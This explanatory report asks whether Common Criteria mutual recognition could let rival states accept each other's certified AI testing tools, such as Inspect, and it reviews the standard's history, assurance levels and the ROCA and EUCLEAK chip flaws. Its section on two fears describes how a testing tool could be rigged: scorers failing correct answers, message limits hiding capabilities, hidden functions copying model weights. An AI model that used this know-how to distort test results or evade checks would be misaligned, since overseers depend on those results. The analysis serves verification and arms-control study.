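# Common Criteria mutual recognition as a model for certifying AI testing software across borders

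## AI testing tools and the basic terms of certification

The Common Criteria is an international standard for examining the security of IT products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards. Governments that belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates, within limits. A company whose firewall has passed in Germany can therefore offer it to a ministry in Japan without paying for a second examination. The arrangement has existed in some form since 1998, which makes it an obvious model for states that want to rely on each other's checks of software.

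AI testing tools are one kind of software that states may need to check in this way. They run tests on an AI model and score the results. If two governments sign an agreement about what their AI models may be able to do, these tools will supply part of the evidence that each side is keeping to it.

### What an AI testing tool consists of

A current example is *Inspect*, open-source software that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops with Meridian Labs. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. Each test has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, typically as a table with a question in one column and the ideal answer or marking guidance in another. The solver gets an answer from the model. It may make a single call to the model, or it may be an agent, which is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool such as a command line, checks the result and tries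 again. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text or by using an AI model to judge it.

Testing tools also include a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where code that the model writes can run without affecting anything else. They also keep logs of each run so that a person can read individual transcripts later.

The documentation includes a small hacking exercise that shows how the parts fit together. The model gets a sandboxed Linux machine and has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". It may submit up to three answers, and the test stops after 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer. Both limits are choices that affect the score. If the limit were ten messages, a model that could have found the flag in 30 might run out of turns, and the log would show a failure even though the code had no errors. Grading also involves choices. When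 Inspect uses a model as the grader, it defaults to the model being tested unless the tester names another one.

AI researchers call the tests that Inspect runs "evaluations" or "evals". In certification, an evaluation is a laboratory's examination of a product, so "model test" is a less ambiguous name for them.

### Why a state might have to accept someone else's tool

Suppose two states agree that neither will release a model able to break into industrial control systems unaided. Each will want evidence about the other's models, and somebody has to supply the testing software. If each state uses only its own tool, their results may conflict, with no rule for choosing between them. If they share one tool, at least one of them relies on software it did not make, unless they build it together.

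*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre, trusted by both sides of an agreement, where a state could repeat computing work it had declared. The centre could confirm, among other things, whether reported results of model tests are correct. Ideally it would release only the answer and keep the model hidden. The report warns that code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could become some of the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The centre would be of little use if its test software came from the other side and nobody had checked it.

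This is a small part of a larger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement is working correctly.

States on good terms have already begun to work on tools together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group made up largely of government AI institutes, held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. A third, on AI agents, brought together Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the UK AI Security Institute. According to an account published by NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), members in one exercise ran the same model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect,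 to start a discussion about making testing toolkits work with each other. The network has since issued shared advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Members of the network could debug code together, but rival states may well refuse to do that. A certificate is attractive to rivals because it would let one state rely on a tool without working with the people who wrote it.

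### Two fears

Nuclear arms control has the most developed account of what could go wrong with a foreign tool, because inspectors there have long needed measuring equipment that both sides could trust. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, written by Brotz at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, separates two roles. The monitor is the party that checks, and it wants correct and complete data. The host is the party under inspection, and it wants to prove its compliance without revealing anything that the agreement does not cover.

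With AI, the monitor's worry is that a testing tool will give wrong results, by mistake or by design, and lead the state that accepts it to false conclusions. A scorer might mark correct answers as failures, so that a dangerous model looks harmless. The tasks might be too easy to reveal anything, or the model's developer might have seen them in advance. The message limit in the hacking exercise suggests that deliberate rigging would be hard to tell from ordinary bad design, because a tight limit could be meant to save money or to hide a capability.

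The host worries that a testing tool does more than advertised. The software needs access to the model, and perhaps to the machines it runs on, so a hidden function could copy the model's weights or map the host's network. Even the advertised functions carry some risk, since the host may not want to hand over a log of the model's full answers to questions about weapons.

One state can easily have both worries about the same tool. Suppose state A makes and certifies a tool that state B accepts. B has to ask whether the results are true when the tool tests A's models. When it tests B's own models, B has to ask what else the tool is doing and whether it might report a violation that never took place.

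Either fear is fairly easy to deal with alone, but one system has to satisfy both parties at once, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out from their work at Los Alamos in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. A barrier that keeps the host's secrets in will also keep the monitor's evidence in, unless the parties agree on some small, harmless piece of information to let through. Both parties also want to be the last to inspect the equipment in private before use, since whoever has it last could alter it. They do share an interest in keeping the design free of any "black box", meaning a part that one side supplied and the other does not fully understand. Brotz describes the common aim as equipment that performs the agreed functions and has no others.

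### Evaluation, certification, accreditation and recognition

Four terms describe how one party comes to rely on another's check, as the example of an electric kettle shows. The manufacturer sends a new kettle to a laboratory for *evaluation*, which means examining it against a written safety standard. The laboratory checks, for instance, that the handle stays cool and that the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry. A national body then reads the laboratory's report and, if the work was sound, issues a certificate. This step is *certification*. Before the evaluation, another organisation had confirmed that the laboratory employs competent people and has no stake in whether the kettle passes. This is *accreditation*, and it applies to the laboratory rather than the product. Finally, *recognition* occurs when a neighbouring country accepts the certificate and lets its shops sell the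 kettle without testing it again.

For IT products the chain is much the same, with more paperwork at the start. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998) follows a product through it. The developer may begin from a protection profile, a reusable statement of security requirements for one kind of product, which a group of users such as a consortium of banks might have written. It builds the product and writes a security target, the statement of what this particular product claims to do. It also chooses and hires the laboratory, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* explains. The laboratory looks at the security target first, because there is no point in testing a product against a muddled claim, and then examines the product and its documentation against the target. If the product passes, the results go to the certification body, a national authority that sets standards for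 the laboratories and monitors their work. The certification body reviews the findings, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public list. (American usage in 1998 was "validation" for this last step, but the process was the same.)

The accepting state comes last in the chain and has probably never handled the product. It relies on a foreign certification body's judgement of the work of a foreign laboratory that the developer paid. Governments in the CCRA have accepted this arrangement, but with reservations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells buyers that a certificate should not be their only measure of risk, and that they should also consider other factors, including a product's country of origin.

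An AI testing tool could go through the same chain, but its developer and certification body are more likely than a kettle's to answer to the same government. This can happen when a government institute writes the tool, as with Inspect. An accepting state would then be relying on a rival government's check of its own work.

The word "certification" also means different things in the arms-control literature and the Common Criteria. For Brotz and for MacArthur and colleagues, certification is the host's own check that the equipment is safe to use and will not leak secrets, while "authentication" is the monitor's check that the data are genuine. Neither check involves a certificate that a third party could rely on. In the Common Criteria, certification is a public act by a national body, and other states can decide whether to recognise it.

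### How the Common Criteria came about

By the end of the 1970s, the US government could see that industry was not producing secure software and had little commercial reason to start. *New vistas on info-system security* (Ware, 1997) describes the bargain that followed in late 1980. Companies would develop secure operating systems at their own expense, and the government would evaluate them free of charge. Companies could then sell the government any system that passed, without further checks. Both sides needed written criteria to work to, and the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover, was published on 15 August 1983. People working in defence wrote it with defence threats in mind.

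All such criteria combine features with assurance. Features are the safeguards that a product is supposed to have. Assurance is the degree of confidence that those features are present, work as intended, resist tampering and do not give an attacker a new way in. Ware adds that assurance indirectly covers whether the software avoids doing things it is not supposed to do. Both fears about an AI testing tool are therefore questions of assurance. Ware calls assurance the big stumbling block, because an evaluation often took longer than the product's life on the market.

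Other countries wanted their own criteria. Canada started work in 1988 and published a first version the next year. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, which the European Commission published in 1991. The Orange Book had tied each set of features to a fixed level of assurance. After seeing how this worked in practice, the Europeans separated the two. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic now faced several sets of criteria with similar requirements, worded differently.

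In June 1993 the seven government organisations behind these criteria agreed to merge them. They issued version 1.0 of the Common Criteria in January 1996, tested it in a number of evaluations, and completed a heavily revised version 2.0 by the spring of 1998. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in 1999. The new text kept features separate from assurance and graded assurance on a seven-level scale according to how deeply the laboratory examines the product.

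A limited form of recognition came before the common standard. In April 1996, NIST and the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised that products evaluated at a low level under the American, Canadian or European criteria were all acceptable where the threat was low. The agencies conceded that full equivalence between the three sets of criteria was not easy to establish, but thought they were similar enough for undemanding uses.

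Agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the formal arrangement on 5 October 1998. The Netherlands had helped to write the criteria but did not sign then because its evaluation programme was not yet running, according to Troy in *Common Criteria News*. Australia and New Zealand had joined by May 2000, when six more countries, including the Netherlands, brought the total to thirteen, as the NSA reported in *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000). The public bodies that signed that month's arrangement ranged from Australia's Defence Signals Directorate and Norway's defence command to the Finnish finance ministry (Common Criteria, 2000).

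The version now in force dates from 8 September 2014, when 26 governments ratified a revision. According to the announcement in the Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), members wanted to raise the general security of certified products without raising their price or delaying their release. They also wanted to stop national requirements from diverging, since a vendor might otherwise have to certify one product several times against nearly identical requirements. To achieve this, they adopted the collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together in an international technical group. The revision also narrowed the range of certificates that members must recognise.

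The arrangement had 36 members in August 2025, and the International Common Criteria Conference's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026) lists further signings for 29 September 2026. The five founding countries were NATO allies, but the 26 members in 2014 included both India and Pakistan, though not China or Russia. Bitter rivalry therefore does not by itself keep two states out of the same arrangement, although joint membership is weak evidence that either would trust the other's certificate for anything important. Could rival states bound by an AI agreement accept AI testing tools certified abroad on the same terms as CCRA members accept each other's firewalls, without evaluating them again?

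## What a Common Criteria certificate says, and what certified products have got wrong

Norway's certificate for a product called TNOR Guard is one page long. The accompanying public report has 22 pages, and the security target on which both depend has 78. Most of what an accepting state would need to know is in the security target. The sec-certs database of certification documents, which researchers at Masaryk University in Brno maintain, lists all three.

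Thales Norway makes TNOR Guard for military and civilian networks. It connects two networks with different security rules, such as a classified one and an ordinary one, and checks each e-mail, chat message or military signal before it crosses. It then releases or blocks the message according to the owner's policy. A mistake could put secrets on an open network, so buyers have good reason to want an outside check.

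### From security target to certificate

A security target follows a fixed order. The developer first describes the product and specifies which part the laboratory will examine, known as the target of evaluation. The developer then lists the threats, the assumptions about where and how people will use the product, and the objectives that address the threats. Finally, the developer picks requirements from the standard's catalogue and explains how the product meets each one.

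Thales's security target for TNOR Guard lists 16 threats, including malware, information leaks and covert channels, which hide outgoing information inside something that looks harmless. Its objectives include controlling information flow, and one of its requirements (FDP_IFC.2 in the catalogue) calls for a policy that covers every flow between the two sides. The target also makes seven assumptions, including that administrators are trained and trustworthy and that somebody controls physical access to the machine. The laboratory takes these as given, so the evaluation offers no protection if one of the buyer's administrators is a spy.

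Thales did not base its target on a protection profile, so it chose the threats and requirements itself. PrimeKey, a Swedish company, used one for EJBCA, its software for issuing the digital certificates that identify websites and people. The profile was written for this kind of product and supplied most of the threats, assumptions and requirements. A buyer can compare two products more easily if both follow the same profile. With a target like TNOR Guard's, the buyer has to work out what the developer left out.

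A Norwegian laboratory, System Sikkerhet, evaluated TNOR Guard. The sponsor was a customer, the IT division of Norway's defence materiel agency. At the assurance level the sponsor requested, evaluators read the design documents and part of the source code, repeat a sample of the developer's tests, add tests of their own and try to break in. They report their findings in an evaluation technical report, which goes to the certification body and stays confidential.

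The certification body, SERTIT, then wrote the shorter, public report. Annex I of the CCRA requires such a report to include the product's exact identity, the assumptions, the configuration the laboratory examined and an account of the testing. SERTIT issued the certificate on 12 May 2022.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that certification typically takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. They also point out that outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation, because laboratories keep their steps, tools and results confidential. A state that accepts a certificate therefore gets the full claims and a summary of the conclusions, but very little of the evidence that connects them.

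### What evaluators see at each level

The seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) determine how much the developer has to hand over and how closely the evaluators examine the product. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), a draft of the part of the standard that defines the levels, builds each one by adding to the one below. The last column of the table shows how strong an attacker the product has to withstand when the evaluators try to break in.

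| Level and official name | What the evaluators receive | What they do | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The product as a customer gets it, its manuals and a basic description of its functions | Test it against the description and search public sources for known weaknesses | Someone who exploits publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Also a basic design, a security architecture and the developer's test results | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests and analyse the design for weaknesses | Basic |
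| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Also a fuller design and evidence of how the developer protects its development site | Check that the developer's tests cover the security functions more completely | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also a modular design and the implementation, such as source code | Study part of the implementation and use it in the search for weaknesses | Enhanced-basic |
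| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Also a design in a semi-formal notation and a well-structured product | Search for weaknesses methodically | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Also a mathematical model of the security functions and a complete mapping from design to implementation | Check the model and search for weaknesses in more depth | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Also a high-level design in mathematical form | Repeat all of the developer's tests | High |

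The step from EAL3 to EAL4 would matter a great deal for an AI testing tool, because up to EAL3 nobody outside the developer has to read the source code. Without reading it, evaluators would have little chance of finding a function that the developer had left out of the documents, such as one that copied the weights of the model under test.

The upper levels are expensive. ISO regards EAL4 as the highest level at which a developer could probably adapt an existing product line at a reasonable cost. Above that, the developer has to plan for the evaluation from the start. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits mathematical analysis.

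Buyers also tend to read too much about security into a higher level. According to Common Criteria India, the Indian certification scheme, a higher EAL does not necessarily mean better security, only that someone has verified the claims more extensively. A product with modest claims can therefore earn a high level. Janovsky and colleagues cite Shapiro's study of a version of Windows that held an EAL4 certificate. The evaluation assumed a well-managed community of users who were not hostile, an assumption that fits the internet poorly.

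### The separate scale for vulnerability analysis

The attacker column comes from a separate scale in the standard, AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators survey publicly known weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.2, they also do their own analysis, and each level after that requires a deeper search and assumes a stronger attacker. EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5.

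The evaluators measure strength as "attack potential". They score each attack they can think of by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attack needs. An attack that needs a team of specialists and a laboratory scores higher than one that a student could carry out in an afternoon. A product passes at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, if no attack within reach of an attacker with high potential succeeds. An attack that scores above the top band does not count against the product, even if an intelligence agency could carry it out.

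Sponsors can raise one component without meeting every requirement of the next level. EAL4 normally includes AVA_VAN.3, but TNOR Guard has AVA_VAN.4, along with an extra requirement on how the developer handles reports of flaws. The usual shorthand for such a package is "EAL4+". The plus sign doesn't show what was added, and another EAL4+ product might have only the requirement on flaw reports and be tested against a weaker attacker. For anyone worried about deliberate attack, the AVA_VAN number is more informative than the EAL.

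### What the certification body vouches for

Annex J of the CCRA prescribes the wording of the certificate. The certification body states that an approved laboratory evaluated the product against a named version of the Common Criteria, and that the laboratory's conclusions are consistent with the evidence. The statement applies only to one version and release of the product, in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, and only together with the full certification report. The body adds that neither it nor any other organisation that recognises the certificate endorses the product or gives any warranty for it.

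An accepting state that relies on a certificate thus has a statement that competent people looked for certain flaws, under certain assumptions, and were satisfied. Nobody has assured it that the product is free of flaws, and it has nobody to hold liable if the product fails.

The assumptions behind a certificate can remove most of its value. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, which many buyers would see as the obvious way to attack it. The same study reports anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the scope of the evaluation to exclude weak parts instead of fixing them.

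AI testing tools would soon run into this problem. PrimeKey's security target for EJBCA assumes a trusted administrator and a physically secure machine, which is sensible for a company that runs the software on its own premises. Under an AI agreement, however, one state's tool may run on machines that the other state controls. If the tool's security target assumed a trusted administrator, the assurance from its certificate would depend on the honesty of the party under inspection.

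### Five years of validity, and the problem of updates

Certificates used to have no expiry date. They stayed valid unless the certification body withdrew them, so a buyer or regulator could not tell whether a product that had passed years earlier was still fit for use. SOG-IS's *Certificate validity*, a paper from a European recognition agreement, justifies a limit on the grounds that attackers' know-how grows, which can make a product unsuitable even if it hasn't changed. In July 2017 the CCRA's technical board decided that certificates would stay on the list of certified products for five years. Since 1 June 2019 older certificates have gone to an archive, as Common Criteria announced. TNOR Guard's certificate runs until May 2027, and EJBCA's expired in April 2026.

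Five years is still a long time for software. The sec-certs database links seven published vulnerabilities to the certified version of EJBCA, and one has a number from 2022, the year after certification. The database makes these links automatically, so some may be wrong. It links none to TNOR Guard, but that shows very little, because it found no entry for that product in the official catalogue it searches.

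When a developer repairs a flaw, the product is no longer the one the laboratory examined. The CCRA development board's rules for this situation, *Assurance Continuity* (CCDB 2021, revised 2024), separate small changes from large ones. For a small change, the developer sends the body that issued the certificate an impact analysis report explaining why the earlier findings still hold. If the body agrees, it adds the new version to the listing and publishes a short maintenance report. A laboratory gets involved only if the developer's way of working has also changed. A large change requires a re-evaluation, in which a laboratory reuses what it can of the old work, and the body issues a new certificate.

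CCEVS, the American certification scheme, reports that a product called CertAgent went through maintenance in 2025. CertAgent follows the same protection profile as EJBCA. Its developer had updated version 8.0 from patch level 0.3 to 0.4, and even this small change required an impact analysis report.

Maintenance does not cover attacks discovered since the original certificate was issued. A sponsor who wants an unchanged product checked against those attacks can ask for a re-assessment, in which a laboratory redoes the vulnerability analysis. The sponsor decides whether to publish the result. The maintenance rules also assume that the certification body has an appropriate level of trust in the developer and the evidence it supplies. Allies may be able to accept this, but a rival state has no reason to share that trust and would see an update that went through maintenance as almost unchecked.

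Users may therefore have to choose between a certified version with a known hole and a repaired version without a certificate. In *Patch Management in ISO/IEC15408 & ISO/IEC18045* (2019), the Spanish laboratory jtsec complained about this and asked the standards committee to take the matter up again. ISO (2023) published an extension to the standard, ISO/IEC TS 9569, under which evaluators examine the manufacturer's process for producing patches in advance but do not test the patched product. This is a reasonable compromise if the manufacturer wants its patches to be good, but it gives weak protection against a manufacturer that might use a patch to hide something harmful in the product.

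The British government stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, explaining that security also depends on design, awareness and quick responses to threats, and that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. It still recognises other members' certificates as giving "a level of confidence".

### Taiwan's citizen cards

The best-known failures come from smart cards and security chips, even though laboratories examine these products more closely than almost any others.

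Taiwan introduced a national digital identity system in 2003. Each citizen's card generated its own pair of cryptographic keys, and the public keys went into an online directory. In *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) took more than two million of these public keys and worked out the private keys for 184 of them.

An RSA public key contains a number *N*, which is the product of two large secret primes. Nobody can find the primes of a well-made key in any reasonable time. But if two cards pick the same prime *p*, their numbers are *N₁ = p · q₁* and *N₂ = p · q₂*, and Euclid's algorithm finds *p* in a fraction of a second. This should never happen if the primes are properly random. The researchers found 103 keys that shared primes. The shared primes had visible patterns, and by searching for primes with similar patterns, the researchers broke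 another 81 keys that shared no primes.

The cards had passed the American and Canadian FIPS 140-2 programme at Level 2, and the chip inside had a German Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. Both the chip and the card were meant to supply good randomness. The flaw went undiscovered for up to ten years after the system started, though finding it required only a public directory and some computing time.

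### ROCA

The flaw known as ROCA lay in a software library that Infineon, a German manufacturer, supplied with its security chips. Nemec and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that the library did not choose its RSA primes freely. It constructed each one by the formula

*p = k · M + (65537ᵃ mod M)*,

where *M* is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. A number of this form has no small factors, which speeds up the search for a prime. But *M* is nearly as large as *p* itself, so the formula allows far fewer primes than a free choice would. It also leaves a fingerprint. Divide the public number *N* by *M*, and the remainder is always a power of 65537. An attacker can therefore pick out the weak keys without ever touching a card, and then use the known structure to find the primes. The researchers estimated that a 1024-bit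 key would take at most three months on one processor core and a 2048-bit key at most 100 years, and an attacker can divide that work among thousands of cores.

The library had been in products certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years. Academics found it, and two of them, Švenda and Matyáš, later worked on the sec-certs study.

Estonia's experience shows how little a certificate helps once something has gone wrong. In June 2017 an Austrian provider warned all EU members about two affected products and named the company that had integrated them, but not Infineon. Estonia's national identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those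 cards. Searching the certificates alone would not have connected the cards to the warning, because someone first had to realise that the products shared the library. Given that knowledge, the sec-certs tool links 16 certificates directly to the flaw and finds another 119 that refer to those 16.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's chips had another flaw, this time in how they sign messages. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to use this flaw to copy a YubiKey 5, a device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. Roche works for NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure chips.

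The device signs with a method called ECDSA. It has a long-term secret *d*, and for each signature it draws a fresh random number *k*. The signature of a message with the digest *h* consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and a number

*s = k⁻¹ · (h + r · d) mod N*.

Everything in this equation is public except *k* and *d*. An attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can solve for *d* and from then on sign as the owner. Infineon computed *k⁻¹* with the extended Euclidean algorithm, an old procedure whose steps take different amounts of time for different numbers. Roche held a probe near the chip, recorded the electromagnetic field during a signature and worked out the timing from the recording. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but Roche defeated this protection.

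An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device and then about a day of computing, which better software could cut to under an hour. The attack also requires skill and expensive equipment. According to heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the official severity score is 4.9, a medium risk. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys because they would be more exposed to ordinary phishing without them.

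The result is much worse for the certification system than the score suggests. Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the faulty part of the library went through about 80 evaluations. Those for the security modules in computers were at AVA_VAN.4, and the rest were at AVA_VAN.5, the top of the scale. One chip family received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. In a conference talk, Roche quotes the product description, which advertises certification "up to Common Criteria EAL6+ (high)".

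Two of the certificate numbers on Roche's list also appear in the ROCA case. One of those chips went through five certifications between 2012 and 2020. From 2017, ROCA gave everyone a reason to examine Infineon's cryptographic code closely, but the signature flaw still got through certification.

### Certificates matched against known vulnerabilities

Three cases that are known because the products failed cannot show how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria website, along with more than 10,000 documents. They then wrote software to match each product to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws, by vendor, version and the wording of the product's name. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 products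 by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

The software found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active and 274 of the archived certificates, or about 7% of the total. That is a lower bound, because only 684 products matched any entry in the database. More than half of those had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products as a whole, since a product often gets its entry because somebody has reported a flaw in it. The true rate lies somewhere between the two figures, and the study cannot narrow it down.

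About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so evaluators had no published report to work from. The other 41% were already public, but some of those may not have affected the certified version, because vendors can apply a patch without changing the version number and the documents rarely mention such patches. Buffer overflows, poor input checking and exposure of sensitive information were the most common flaws, much as they are in uncertified open-source software.

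The researchers also tested whether deeper scrutiny goes with fewer flaws. A product's EAL had practically no relation to its number of vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.02). Higher EALs did go with lower average severity (−0.28), and higher AVA_VAN levels had a slightly stronger link (−0.34). These correlations are modest and may not reflect the scrutiny itself, because products that reach high levels are often small and simple, and simple products may have milder flaws anyway. The researchers had to exclude smart cards from this analysis because their makers rarely report flaws to the database, which held only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, one of them ROCA. The correlations therefore don't cover the products with the most demanding evaluations.

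The team read maintenance reports for 25 updates to products in which somebody had found a vulnerability after certification. One update dealt with the vulnerability by changing the manual to tell users to keep the affected feature switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. In several others, the developer argued that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product and gave the reasons in an impact analysis report that outsiders are not allowed to read.

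*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced which certified products depend on which others and found that about a dozen components support at least a tenth of all certified products. A flaw in one of them can therefore undermine certificates from several countries at once, as happened with Infineon's library.

### When a flaw refutes a certificate

Defenders of the Common Criteria usually respond to such cases by saying that a certificate covers only the claims in the security target, under the stated assumptions, so a flaw outside those claims does not invalidate it. They are right about some of these failures.

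It holds for the network camera. If somebody breaks into one over a hostile network, the laboratory made no mistake, because it never claimed to test for that. It also holds for a cryptographic toolbox from the chip maker Atmel that was involved in a flaw called Minerva. The toolbox offered a secure set of functions and a fast set, and its security target stated plainly that the fast set had no protection against certain physical attacks. A card maker probably used the fast functions by mistake. The toolbox did what its certificate covered, so the fault lies with the card and with the evaluators who missed the mistake.

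The German certificate for the chip in Taiwan's cards might still be sound, if the fault lay in how the card's software used the chip's random numbers. But that would not excuse the finished card, because its purpose was to generate keys that nobody else could work out.

Defenders of Common Criteria can argue that the flaw behind ROCA was outside the standard's scope, but the argument is weak. The standard excludes the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms and lets each national scheme decide whether to check it. Read strictly, that exclusion covers Infineon's flawed method for generating primes. But the RSA library was part of the evaluated product, and Infineon designed the method itself, so there was no standard behind it that an evaluator could have taken on trust.

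That defence fails for EUCLEAK. Secure chips are meant to protect their keys even when an attacker has the chip in hand, and AVA_VAN.5 means that evaluators looked for such attacks and judged that the product would withstand a highly capable attacker. A defender could still argue that the attack scores above the top band because it took Roche so long to work out. The certificate would then stand, but the defender would have to admit that one small company can exceed the strongest attacker on the scale.

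A broader defence, which works for every case, is that the certification body vouches only that an approved laboratory followed the method and that its conclusions fit the evidence. On this reading, not even EUCLEAK shows that any of the 80 or so certificates was false. But no flaw could ever contradict such a statement, so it gives little guidance on whether to trust the product. An accepting state can reasonably treat a certificate as good evidence that the product has the security functions in its target, that they work in the evaluated configuration, and that an attacker of the stated strength would probably not find an easy way in, but as poor evidence that no subtle flaw exists.

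Friendly governments can manage with that, since they mostly fear carelessness and will hear about flaws sooner or later. Rival governments also have to consider whether a flaw is deliberate. Nobody has shown that Infineon's flaws were anything but mistakes, yet competent laboratories missed one of them for 14 years. A state trying to plant an equally subtle flaw in an AI testing tool would have had good odds of getting it certified, and could have called it a mistake if someone found it.

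## Why recognition stops at low assurance levels

For most products, CCRA members recognise the results in a foreign certificate only up to EAL2, even if the laboratory evaluated the product at a higher level. The limit was EAL4 until 2014, when members lowered it because they wanted results that laboratories in different countries could reproduce.

### What members agree to recognise

Under the CCRA's definition, a state that recognizes foreign certificates acknowledges that the foreign laboratory and certification body appear to have worked in a duly professional manner, and declares its intention to give their certificates equal weight. The words "appear" and "intention" are cautious, and the accepting state can change its mind without breaking any law. The May 2000 version of the CCRA had no binding legal effect, and its members agreed never to try to enforce it in court.

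Article 2 limits which results members recognise. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2026), a certificate can qualify at EAL1 or EAL2, with or without the extra requirements for how the developer handles reports of flaws (flaw remediation). It can also qualify through a collaborative protection profile (cPP), in which case the evaluators' tasks may come from any level up to EAL4. Members should treat a certificate at EAL3 or higher without a cPP as if it were at EAL2.

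A cPP can go further because it specifies in advance what evaluators of one type of product have to do. The international technical community that writes it needs the endorsement of the CCRA's management committee. Under Annex K, the community may go beyond EAL2 only if it shows that different national schemes can reproduce the work. Laboratories in South Korea and Canada that follow the same instructions should reach the same verdict on a product.

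Annex K also holds products to the exact content of the profile. According to *General statements on certification* from Germany's certification body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a CCRA certificate under a cPP cannot claim additional security functions or higher assurance. If a German customer needs more, BSI issues two certificates from a single evaluation, one under the CCRA and one under a European agreement that allows the additional claims.

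An evaluation can follow a protection profile and still be shallow. A 2024 Dutch certificate for CyberArk's Privileged Access Manager, which controls administrators' accounts, follows a protection profile but includes vulnerability analysis only at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level.

### Why deeper examination is harder to repeat

At the lower levels, much of the work is comparing the product with its description and repeating some of the developer's tests, so two competent laboratories should mostly agree. At EAL4, evaluators also choose which parts of the source code to study and which possible weaknesses to pursue. One team might study the login code while another studies the update mechanism, and one might find a flaw that the other misses.

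The drafters of the 2000 arrangement accepted that no criteria could cover every eventuality and that evaluators and their supervisors would often have to rely on expert judgement. BSI also considers that high assurance depends more on evaluators' knowledge and skill. In *Reflections on Security Assurance*, atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, contrasts the Common Criteria's open-ended search for vulnerabilities with compliance testing.

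Secrecy also makes it hard to check a foreign team's judgement. An accepting state would need the design documents, the source code and the laboratory's full technical report, which may describe vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. Under the European agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), a laboratory or certification body may disclose a company's commercial secrets only with the company's written consent. A sceptical state could buy a product certified at EAL2 and repeat many of the tests itself, but it could not repeat a source code review without access to the code.

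### How the ceiling fell from EAL4 to EAL2

The 2000 arrangement covered EAL1 to EAL4 for every type of product. In Paris on 17 September 2012, the CCRA Management Committee agreed on a different approach, described in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Several countries would use the same cPPs when buying products, which all members agreed would help to produce repeatable and comparable results. Two unnamed members opposed limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without a cPP.

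Vendors wanted shared profiles too, and Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* argued for them as a way to reduce repeat certification. A reader who defended the American scheme on atsec's blog raised the old complaint about slow evaluations. The reader thought vulnerability analysis was the only area where some subjectivity was acceptable, and that the new approach left it intact.

Gerald Krummeck, the head of a German laboratory, objected in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that no checklist could be detailed enough, because products of the same type still differ. Krummeck compared evaluators to doctors, who may use a checklist to avoid missing a step but should be able to diagnose a disease that isn't on it. Two judges can also reach different verdicts on one case, and the remedy is to make them explain their reasoning so a higher court can review it. Krummeck inferred that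 some countries no longer trusted others' certificates at the old levels, and thought the committee should have raised the weaker laboratories' standards.

The change also affected who paid for evaluations. atsec (2012) argued that recognition lets a developer spread the cost of an evaluation over a worldwide market. A customer who demands an evaluation outside the arrangement bears the whole cost. Under the new ceiling, a government that wanted EAL4 for a product without a cPP could expect foreign buyers to cover less of the evaluation's cost.

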